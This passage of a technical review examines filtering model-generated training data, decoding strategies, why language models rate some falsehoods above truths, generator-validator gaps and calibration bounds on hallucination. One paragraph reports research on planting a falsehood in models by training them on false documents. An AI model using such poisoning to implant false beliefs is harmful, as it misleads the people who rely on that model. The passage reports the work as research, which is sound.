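The student improved as its training set shrank. The middle version scored 1.4 points higher than the model trained on human-written triples, which is within sampling error, but the strictest version scored six points higher, which is outside it. The student improved by nine points, about half the 18-point improvement in its training triples.

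This test favours strict filtering because raters judged only whether each inference was acceptable, so a student that always gave a safe answer would score well. The student may also have learned the raters' habits through the critic. Still, discarding half of the valid triples was worthwhile for short statements and a one-shot test of acceptability.

### Filtering worked solutions

Newer experiments mostly filter reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions a model writes before its final answer. Filtering helps much less consistently in these experiments.

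Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, had the open model DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied different filters, and for each filter trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the answers that passed. For mathematics questions, the student averaged 41.6 on eight benchmarks when trained on a random half of the answers, 40.0 when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified, and 41.9 when trained on all 63,200. For code and science, some filters worked better than others, but none worked clearly better than keeping every answer. Guha and colleagues dropped the filtering step from their final recipe.

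Selecting traces with correct answers helped more in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), where a 14-billion-parameter student learned from a weaker model's traces. The student scored 53.5% after training only on traces with correct answers and 50.0% after training on all traces. Yet it scored 50.3% after training only on traces with incorrect answers.

Reasoning traces with wrong answers can still be useful, because the checker judges only the final answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with correct answers from the open model Gemma-2-27B. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the model counted the same course selections more than once and reached the right total by luck. A filter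 can therefore have perfect precision on final answers and still pass a lot of bad reasoning. It can also reject good answers, because rule-based checkers sometimes fail to recognise an answer that is equivalent to the reference (*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, 2026). A commonsense triple has no intermediate steps, so a student model can learn much less from an invalid one.

Chandra and colleagues also measured how a student model's accuracy changes as flawed solutions are added to its training data. They mixed solutions that reached the right answer with thoroughly flawed ones, which Gemma wrote on request using invented formulas and false lemmas. A 2-billion-parameter student scored 23% on a set of competition problems when none of the solutions were flawed, 18% when 25% were, 14% when 50% were, and 8% when all were. It scored 19% with ordinary wrong traces, which the model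 had produced while attempting correct solutions. The damage therefore depends on how wrong the invalid examples are, which precision does not measure.

The effect of training on wrong traces also depends on the task. On grade-school word problems, the same student learned slightly more from wrong traces than from correct ones. On Countdown, where the solver must combine given numbers to hit an exact target, the student scored 16% after training on wrong traces and 36% after training on correct ones.

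Filtering on correctness also removes hard problems from the student's training data at a higher rate than easy ones, because models fail most on hard problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), 421 of about 1,000 traces were correct, and dropping the rest removed most of the long, exploratory ones. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Students trained on the full set adjusted the length of their reasoning to the problem's difficulty, while those trained on the correct traces mostly did not. The full set was also more than twice as large, so size may explain part of this difference.

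*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes an even harder set, on which the demonstrator model solved only 768 problems unaided. After training on these solutions, the student scored 59.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 60.6% for the baseline. Adding traces the demonstrator produced with hints on the other problems, then removing the visibly defective ones, raised the score by more than four points over the 768 alone. No threshold could have achieved this gain, because the demonstrator produced valid solutions to those other problems only after receiving hints.

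Diversity can matter more than quality when the test differs from the training data. In *SPARQ* (2025), filtering generated problems for quality helped on familiar kinds of problem, while filtering for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones. Filtering for both worked best overall.

### Can a threshold be too strict?

The theory of training on verified data supports filtering but gives no general rule for how much to keep. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that synthetic data selected by a perfect verifier trained a classifier as well as clean data did. When the verifiers were imperfect, the best one depended on how much data the user selected.

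*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that a threshold can be too strict even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The setting is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. A model first fitted to real data generates answers with random noise, and the verifier accepts those within a distance δ of the truth. The model is then retrained on the accepted answers.

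Suppose the noise is large compared with the initial model's error. Halving a small threshold δ roughly halves the number of accepted answers, but it also halves their typical error, so the squared error falls to a quarter. If retraining can change every weight, the smaller errors outweigh the smaller sample, and a stricter threshold helps. If retraining can change only some of the weights, as in many fine-tuning methods that save compute, the frozen weights contribute an error that does not shrink with δ. Fewer samples then make the estimate noisier, and the total error first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. Language models are far more complicated, but users often retrain only some of their weights too.

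*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that is repeatedly retrained on those of its own outputs that a verifier accepts. One round of filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's biases, so it helps only if the reduction in error is larger than the added bias. Over many rounds, the model converges to the assumptions built into the verifier. A stricter threshold speeds up this convergence but does not change what the model converges to.

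Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds, each time keeping the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's distance from real images (a standard score on which lower is better) fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved for several rounds and then levelled off when they kept the 12.5% of summaries closest to human references. Without filtering, it did not improve meaningfully.

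There is also no settled rule for how the best share to keep changes with the scale of training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the filtering of ordinary web text after accounting for noise.

### Conservative decoding as an alternative

A user can also trade variety for accuracy during decoding, the procedure that turns the model's token probabilities into text. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps those with the highest overall likelihood.

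*How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continued the openings of popular Wikipedia articles. Human annotators used Wikipedia to mark each sentence as supported, refuted or impossible to check. The third column below is the nearest equivalent to precision because it excludes the sentences marked impossible to check.

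| Decoding method | Supported, of all sentences | Supported, of checkable sentences | Repetitions | Distinct supported, of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 27.2% | 41.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| Greedy | 32.5% | 42.2% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
| Beam search | 44.6% | 64.6% | 38.7% | 20.1% |
| Delayed beam search | 35.4% | 50.2% | 25.0% | 23.3% |

Beam search greatly raised the share of supported sentences and produced fewer false ones than sampling did. But it produced no more distinct supported sentences, because the extra ones were all repeats. Delayed beam search, the researchers' own compromise, samples the start of each sentence and finishes it with beam search. It produced the most distinct supported sentences, with precision between that of the other two methods.

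To match beam search, a filter on the sampled text would have to raise precision from 41.4% to 64.6%. By the odds formula, it would have to keep valid sentences at about 2.6 times the rate at which it keeps invalid ones. West and colleagues' critic had a ratio of 2.1 at its mildest threshold and 2.9 at the next, where it discarded a fifth of the valid triples. A critic that good at judging encyclopedic facts could therefore compete with beam search, but facts are probably harder for a small critic to judge than everyday plausibility.

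Newer work mostly studies temperature, a setting that sharpens the token probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) defines precision as how much of a model's output is plausible and recall as how much of the range of real text the model covers, so both terms describe the generator, not a filter. The paper finds that lowering the temperature can raise precision, but raising it often fails to increase recall and can reduce it. In most contexts only a few tokens are acceptable, and a high temperature moves probability to the many thousands that are not. The paper proposes training the model for recall first and then lowering the temperature.

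Two other studies fit this account. In *p-less Sampling* (2025), outputs at high temperatures were more varied but less accurate on science questions. Shypula and colleagues found that both very low and very high temperatures reduce the number of distinct valid programs.

For modern models, decoding may affect the variety of output less than training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that sampling from a base model at a lower temperature than its recommended settings reduced the semantic diversity of its output by 11%, while training the same model on reasoning traces reduced it by 62%. A user who needs varied output may therefore gain more by choosing a different model than by adjusting the temperature.

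Conservative decoding needs no labels and discards no generated text. But it fixes the trade-off between precision and recall before generation, so changing the trade-off means generating everything again. With stored critic scores, a user can change the threshold at any time. Conservative decoding also relies on the same signal as a likelihood filter. Massarelli and colleagues found that sentences with a higher average log-probability were more often supported, which is why beam search worked. Where a model gives a false sentence a high probability, beam search will favour that sentence, just as a likelihood filter would.

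## Why does a model give some false statements more probability than true ones?

Truth affects a statement's likelihood, because people mostly write what they believe. But length, familiar wording and the number of alternative answers affect it too, and any of these can outweigh truth. Some falsehoods are also common in the training data.

### Length and familiar wording

Likelihood falls with length, so a model can give a short false answer more probability than a longer true one, and even a small difference in length can matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, they were on average about half a character shorter than the correct ones,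 and the models gave the correct solution 43.5 to 48.8% of the pair's combined probability, depending on model size. When the two solutions were equally long, the correct one received 46.7 to 49.3%, so length explained roughly half of the shortfall from 50%.

Familiar wording also raises a statement's probability, so a false answer in everyday words can get more probability than a true one in rare words. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Both are correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but a model will give the first far more probability because people use it far more often. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where a false answer gets more probability than a correct one. When asked for the most populous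 nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" more probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" more than "U.S. of A."

The two effects combine in longer texts. One prompt from Rodriguez and colleagues asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, such as [name]. A short, generic email with only a few placeholders had a higher likelihood than one that followed the instruction.

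Token-mean NLL corrects for length and may also help with rare wording. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the tokens in a typical vocabulary are about equally frequent, so a phrase made of rare words tends to need more tokens. Its token count is therefore a crude measure of its rarity.

### Several phrasings of one answer

Holtzman and colleagues identified another cause, which they call surface form competition. A model's probabilities over all possible strings sum to one, so different phrasings of the same answer have to share probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but most of the probability for that idea goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are not on the list, so "puddle" can get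 more probability than "whirlpool bath".

Reversing questions from COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, isolates the effect. In the original direction, GPT-3 scores possible endings to "The bar closed because". It gives "it was crowded" more probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers the ending's log-probability from about −16 to −20, roughly a fiftyfold drop in probability, although the explanation is just as good. In the reversed direction, GPT-3 reads each cause first and scores the same words, "the bar closed". Their log-probability is then about −12 after either time, which is higher than after "it was crowded".

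Holtzman and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that this competition is the main reason uncorrected likelihood does badly. Reversing the whole dataset raised the accuracy of uncorrected likelihood for four of eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversed sentences can sound less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

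*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition as the probability that goes to synonyms of the listed options, and gives a condition under which it cannot change the model's choice. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to the best option, 0.15 to the next and 0.30 to unlisted strings. Even if all of those strings were rewordings of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, so the first option would still rank highest. The paper also found that getting a model to put more probability on the listed options did not always make it more accurate.

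The remedy that Holtzman and colleagues propose is a frequency correction, similar in principle to the one that Feldman and colleagues had used for commonsense triples:

score(y) = log P(y | question) − log P(y | short lead-in)

The lead-in is a fragment, just "because" in the bar example, that signals the type of answer but leaves out the question. The score therefore measures how much more probable the question makes the answer, so a rare phrase can score as well as a common one. The accuracies below (%) are for the largest GPT-3 model, which picked the option with the best score.

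| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Token-mean | Frequency-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 datasets tested with this model. It gained almost 25 points over raw likelihood on OpenBookQA but lost 10 on ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues found that many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, so familiar wording helps identify them, and the correction removes that clue. The wrong endings in HellaSwag come from GPT-2 and often read strangely on their own, and the correction discards that evidence too. A frequency correction therefore helps only where common wording has little to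 do with validity. A user who does not know whether this holds for a new kind of statement needs some labeled examples to find out.

### Several correct answers

A question can also have several correct answers that differ in meaning. There are seven noble gases, and a model asked to name one has to divide its probability among them. If it did this evenly and made no mistakes, each would get 1/7, or about 0.14. On a question with only one correct answer, the same model might give that answer 0.75 and a wrong one 0.20. Any single threshold high enough to reject the wrong answer would also reject all seven noble gases. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms would not help, because helium and neon are different answers.

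Likelihood is better at picking out the right answer when wrong answers vary, because they share probability among them. Suppose a problem appears in the training data equally often with the right solution and with a wrong one, and that the errors take ten equally common forms. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The right solution would be more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together would also have a probability of 0.5.

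Krestnikov measured how much this matters by adding up the probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem. In the 86-million-parameter model, the right solution had a lower token-mean NLL than the wrong one from the training data in 87.4% of cases, but it had 59.0% of the combined probability of all the candidates. In three smaller models, the right solution had the lower NLL in 72 to 89% of comparisons but less than half of the combined probability.

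A filter can use this advantage because it only has to rank individual outputs, whatever the reason the right ones score higher. But the advantage depends on the errors being inconsistent. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule, the right solution had no advantage in models of any of the four sizes.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Outside mathematics, the obvious source of consistent errors is popular belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, on subjects such as health, law and superstition, to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high likelihood under the distribution of the training text. A model that has learned this text better will give such answers more probability. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that it will shatter into a million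 pieces, while the version with 175 billion parameters answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The best model Lin and colleagues tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person, and the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. In a multiple-choice version, they computed the likelihood of each true and false reference answer and scored the model by the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than guessing. These figures overstate how often likelihood fails, because the questions were designed to defeat GPT-3. Lin and colleagues discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, kept 437, and used what they had learned to write the other 380.

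*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The wording of an option often revealed whether it was true. Since likelihood also depends on wording, some of the models' poor scores may have come from how the researchers phrased the answers rather than from the misconceptions themselves.

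The original team responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and format. Its announcement, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, says the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. That model is now old, and it read both answers before choosing, so its score doesn't show which answer had the higher likelihood. Even in this version, according to *Judging by the cover*, a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones without the question, using only six surface features such as negations, hedging and word count.

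Experiments that control the training data give cleaner evidence that repetition makes a falsehood probable. Krestnikov's consistent false rule appeared as often as the truth and received about half of the probability once length was equal. One exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, for which the correct version received 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. These small models were trained only on mathematics, and nothing else in the data could have shown that the rule was false. Web training data may also include explanations of why a myth is wrong.

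Larger models can still learn a planted falsehood. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models chose the planted answer 95.8 to 100% of the time when asked directly. But in a game that depended on the same claim, they chose the planted option 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. A planted falsehood may therefore affect a model's direct answers much more than its other output.

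### Why likelihood works better on matched pairs

Most of these distortions shrink when two statements differ only in the point at issue. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why, in a theory about grammar. They treat a sentence as the product of a message, m, and a form, g, which is either grammatical or contains an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over the messages and forms that could have produced it:

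P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Most sentences are grammatical, so the sum has a simple approximation. The probability of a grammatical sentence is about P(m), the probability of its message. The probability of an ungrammatical sentence is about P(m) for the message it was meant to express, multiplied by a small factor ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of errors a writer could have made.

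If one sentence in a hundred contains an error, and there are typically ten possible errors, then the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair (two sentences with the same message that differ by one error) is 1,000 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. But messages differ in probability by much more than that. If one message is 5,000 times more common than another, a sentence that expresses the common message with one error is still five times more probable than a correct sentence that expresses the rare one. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" more probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because people seldom write about several moons.

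Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the theory predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. In pairs that people had rated for acceptability, the difference in log-probability also correlated with the difference in ratings.

The most important result for filtering comes from the English data. Within minimal pairs, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues then pooled the sentences and measured how well a score separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. They tried raw likelihood, token-mean likelihood and three other adjustments for length or word frequency, and AUROC never exceeded 0.75. Both figures give the chance that a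 grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, so they can be compared directly. Adjusting for length helped somewhat, but no score worked as well on the pooled sentences as on matched pairs.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) disputes that minimal pairs are a fair test. It compares 50 grammatical sentences with altered versions, some rarer but still grammatical and others odd in meaning, and concludes that even these matched comparisons don't reliably reveal what is impossible in a language.

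The theory applies to truth only by analogy. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is grammatical, so its error lies in the message. If false messages are usually less common than the true ones they resemble, the same arithmetic applies, and comparing this sentence with "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would be a much better test than comparing it with an unrelated sentence. But bad grammar almost always makes a sentence rarer, while a falsehood can be more common than the truth, as with the broken mirror. Using matched pairs removes differences in length and topic but can't correct for how often a mistake is repeated.

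### Plausible and implausible events

A test closer to factual filtering uses pairs of sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other an implausible one. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, on such pairs. The table shows how often the plausible sentence had the higher likelihood, as a range over the six models. The last column shows how often it had the higher average rating from people.

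| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Likelihood | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 91–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 71–82% | 95% |

The last kind of pair is the hardest because both sentences use the same words and both events are possible. It is also the closest to many real factual errors in model output, where the right people appear with their roles swapped.

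Asking the models about plausibility gave much worse results. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of four prompts. The instruction-tuned Mistral was an exception. When shown both sentences from the hardest kind of pair and asked which was more plausible, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for its likelihood. But its accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, with a yes-or-no question that defined plausibility at length. Instruction tuning had also made its likelihood less useful on these pairs, as the base version's likelihood was right 82% of the time.

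Kauf and colleagues also found that an error lowers the probability of a single word more consistently than that of the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak" makes sense if the previous sentence says that she dressed up as a canary, but not if it only calls her a cute child. In 90 to 99% of such cases, the models gave the key word, here "beak", more probability in the sensible context. They did the same for the whole sentence in 76 to 84% of cases. The models adapted quickly after an unexpected word and sometimes gave the following words more probability than in the sensible context. A filter that scores whole statements can therefore miss a single wrong word.

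This advantage for likelihood seems to depend on the size of the model. In the earlier comparison of commonsense critics, asking the much larger GPT-3.5 for a verdict worked better than using its perplexity. Pasternak (2026) tested both methods in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, using 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to recognise where the emphasis in a sentence belongs. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is right and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is wrong. The test used 282 such pairs, each repeated with eight kinds of emphasis, such as capitals and bold type.

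Likelihood beat guessing in all 17 models and beat prompting in the smaller ones, but prompting did better in some larger models. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time when it saw both, well above the result for its likelihood. Pasternak suggests that models seldom produce unrequested emphasis, so the low probability of the emphasis hides the difference between the two sentences. When the model only has to read the sentences, its probability of writing them doesn't matter.

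To check this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which made the sentences even stranger. Likelihood lost more accuracy than the forced choice did. The forced choice was significantly better in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

A filter cannot easily use a forced choice, because it usually has one statement to judge and no matched alternative. The closest equivalent in this experiment was a yes-or-no question about a single sentence. It did worse than the forced choice, and with the random symbols it did about as well as guessing. The experiment also tested emphasis rather than plainly false statements, which Pasternak lists among the things still to test.

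### Correcting likelihood with a request for wrong answers

Models often give high probability to an answer they reject when asked to check it, or low probability to one they accept. Researchers call this the generator-validator gap. Rodriguez and colleagues derive how the probability of generating an answer should relate to the judgement of its validity in an idealised agent. This agent may be unsure which answers are valid, but it never gives an answer it considers invalid when asked for a correct one, or an answer it considers valid when asked for a wrong one.

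Let V be the probability, in the agent's judgement, that an answer y is valid. Let a be the chance that it gives y when asked for a correct answer, if it considers y valid. Let b be the chance that it gives y when asked for a wrong answer, if it considers y invalid. Both are averages over the agent's uncertainty about all the other answers. Then:

P(y | asked for a correct answer) = V · a

P(y | asked for a wrong answer) = (1 − V) · b

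Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives the odds that the agent judges y valid:

V / (1 − V) = P(y | asked for a correct answer) / P(y | asked for a wrong answer) × r, where r = b / a

The equation is exact for this agent as long as V is neither 0 nor 1. To use it on a real model, Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1. This means the model is about as likely to mention a valid answer when asked for a correct one as to mention an invalid answer when asked for a wrong one. If a word is rare, a and b should both be small, so its rarity cancels out.

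Suppose a model gives these probabilities when asked for a noble gas and when asked for something that is not one:

| Answer | Asked for a noble gas | Asked for a wrong answer | Ratio | V if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 95% |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Oganesson | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 | 95% |

Raw likelihood ranks hydrogen, a wrong answer, above oganesson, a right one. The ratio ranks oganesson level with helium and far above hydrogen. Even a large error in r would not reverse this order, because r for oganesson would have to fall to 0.005 before its odds dropped to hydrogen's 0.1.

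Nobody can measure r directly, and it may not be near 1 for every question. There are seven noble gases but countless things that are not, so each wrong answer should get a much smaller share of the probability than each right one. That makes b smaller than a, and r well below 1. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so r would be 1. These differences between questions do not affect the ranking of answers to a single question if r is similar for all of them. But a filter that applies one threshold to many questions would work only if r were also similar across questions.

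Rodriguez and colleagues tested two corrections on models without extra training. One subtracts the log-probability the answer gets when the prompt asks for a wrong answer, as in the derivation. The other subtracts the log-probability the answer gets with no prompt, which is simpler but only approximates the theory. They compared both with raw likelihood and with the odds the same model gave to "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the answer was valid. The table gives AUROC on a scale where 50 is guessing. They used Gemma-2-9b-it for instructions and categories, and Gemma-4-31b-it for code.

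| Task | Raw likelihood | Corrected, no prompt | Corrected, wrong-answer prompt | Yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 78.4 |
| Python code | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 | 90.8 |
| Category membership | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 94.9 |

Both corrections improve on raw likelihood in every task, so a good part of the generator-validator gap comes from how common the wording is. On instructions, the better correction scores slightly higher than the verdict, but the lead means little because another table in the paper gives 78.2 for the same corrected score. On code and categories, the verdict is still 18 and 14 points ahead. Asking the model for a verdict, where possible, would therefore usually help more than correcting its likelihood.

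The researchers' method of building the answers probably exaggerates the gains. They capitalised the variable names in every correct program to make correct code improbable. This puts raw likelihood at a disadvantage. It also lowers the correct programs' probability without the prompt, so subtracting that probability raises their scores whether or not the model can recognise correct code. On instructions, the raw score is a sum over all tokens, so subtracting another sum over the same tokens also removes much of the effect of length. The paper doesn't report token-mean likelihood, which might have achieved part of the gain without extra computation.

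The researchers judged validity with unit tests for code, rule-based checks plus a language model for instructions, and published category lists with a cutoff they chose. Other models wrote most of the answers. For instructions, the researchers produced invalid answers by deliberately breaking the prompt's requirements. They computed AUROC separately for each prompt and averaged the results.

A filter on a model's own samples must rank answers to unrelated questions against one another, which this experiment never required. The filter's input also consists mostly of answers to which the model assigns high probability. In the invented example, oganesson would appear about once in 500 samples, so keeping it would hardly change the filtered output. The most important errors for such a filter to remove are the high-probability ones near the top of the ranking. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge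 that they don't show any effect on a model's single most probable answer.

They then fine-tuned the models so that corrected likelihood ranked answers in the same order as the verdict. On new prompts, the best AUROC for the models in the table rose to 85.1 for instructions, 94.2 for code and 92.5 for categories. But the training used labelled answers as well as the model's own verdicts, so a likelihood trained this way needs labels just as a critic does. It could also have learned that programs with capitalised variables are correct.

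## If a model is calibrated, can its probabilities expose its errors?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. Some models come close, at least for short answers. Whether calibration helps a filter depends on how much the confidence varies between answers and on what the probability refers to.

### Calibration without detection

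Suppose a model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and a filter can only keep or discard them all. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the similar example of a forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day.

A second model, also right 70% of the time, might give half its answers 95% confidence and the other half 45%, and be calibrated at both levels. Keeping only the high-confidence half gives 95% precision and 68% recall, and the AUROC is 0.80. Calibrated confidence therefore helps a filter only if it varies. When it does, the user can calculate precision and recall from the confidences without labelling any answers.

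A score can also rank answers well without being calibrated. If the second model reported 60% and 50% instead of 95% and 45%, the AUROC would still be 0.80, but the user would need labels to find the precision at a given threshold. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 35 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.20.

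### Calibrated to truth or to text

Researchers also call a language model calibrated when its probabilities match how often things appear in text. In Kalai and Vempala's definition, pieces of information that the model generates with a probability of about z should each occur, on average, in about a fraction z of natural text. They define calibration on information instead of single tokens because early models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on tokens but mostly wrote gibberish.

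This kind of calibration compares a statement's probability with its frequency, not with its chance of being true. A calibrated model should give a very low probability to a true statement about an obscure person, because hardly any text contains it.

### Using a language model as a validity classifier

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use calibration to text to explain why a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) makes errors even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that decides whether a text is valid, then show that its classification mistakes set a minimum for the errors in the text it generates.

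| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V, E | The valid texts and the plausible but wrong ones; \|V\| and \|E\| are their numbers |
| p | The distribution of training text, which is all valid |
| p̂ | The base model's distribution over texts |
| err | The chance that a text the model generates is wrong |
| err_iiv | The classifier's misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| δ | The difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's output that have a model probability above 1/\|E\| |

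The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of its test cases come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, there are 364 invalid texts for each valid one, and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0027 − 0.01, or about 18.7%.

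The proof has a separate case for each of the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts a wrong text, the model generates that text with probability above 1/|E|, while the test draws it with probability 1/(2|E|). Each such text therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to reject a valid text. If 20% of training text falls below the threshold, rejecting it adds 10 percentage points to err_iiv. The model also puts about 20% of its own probability below the threshold, within δ. Most of that probability must go to errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|.

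Guessing a birthday is a case where the bound nearly equals the model's error rate. A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on the half of the test made up of correct answers. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0 and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

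The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 65% of the training text, but the model assigns them only 60% of its probability. Scaling up their probabilities by the same factor would lower the average NLL, which is what pretraining minimises. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should learn it. A small δ is a weak requirement, though, since even a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of 0.

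### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from the training data. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If every question has at least m wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%:

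err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%. With 10,000 examples and the same singleton rate, the third term alone is about 0.90, so the bound is negative and gives no information. For large datasets, the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

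Singletons matter because of Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the fraction of items that appear once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model must give facts missing from its training data roughly the probability they have in natural text. Because it cannot tell the true versions from the false ones, nearly all of this probability goes to false ones. The singletons are not themselves the errors, since a model can memorise a fact it has seen once.

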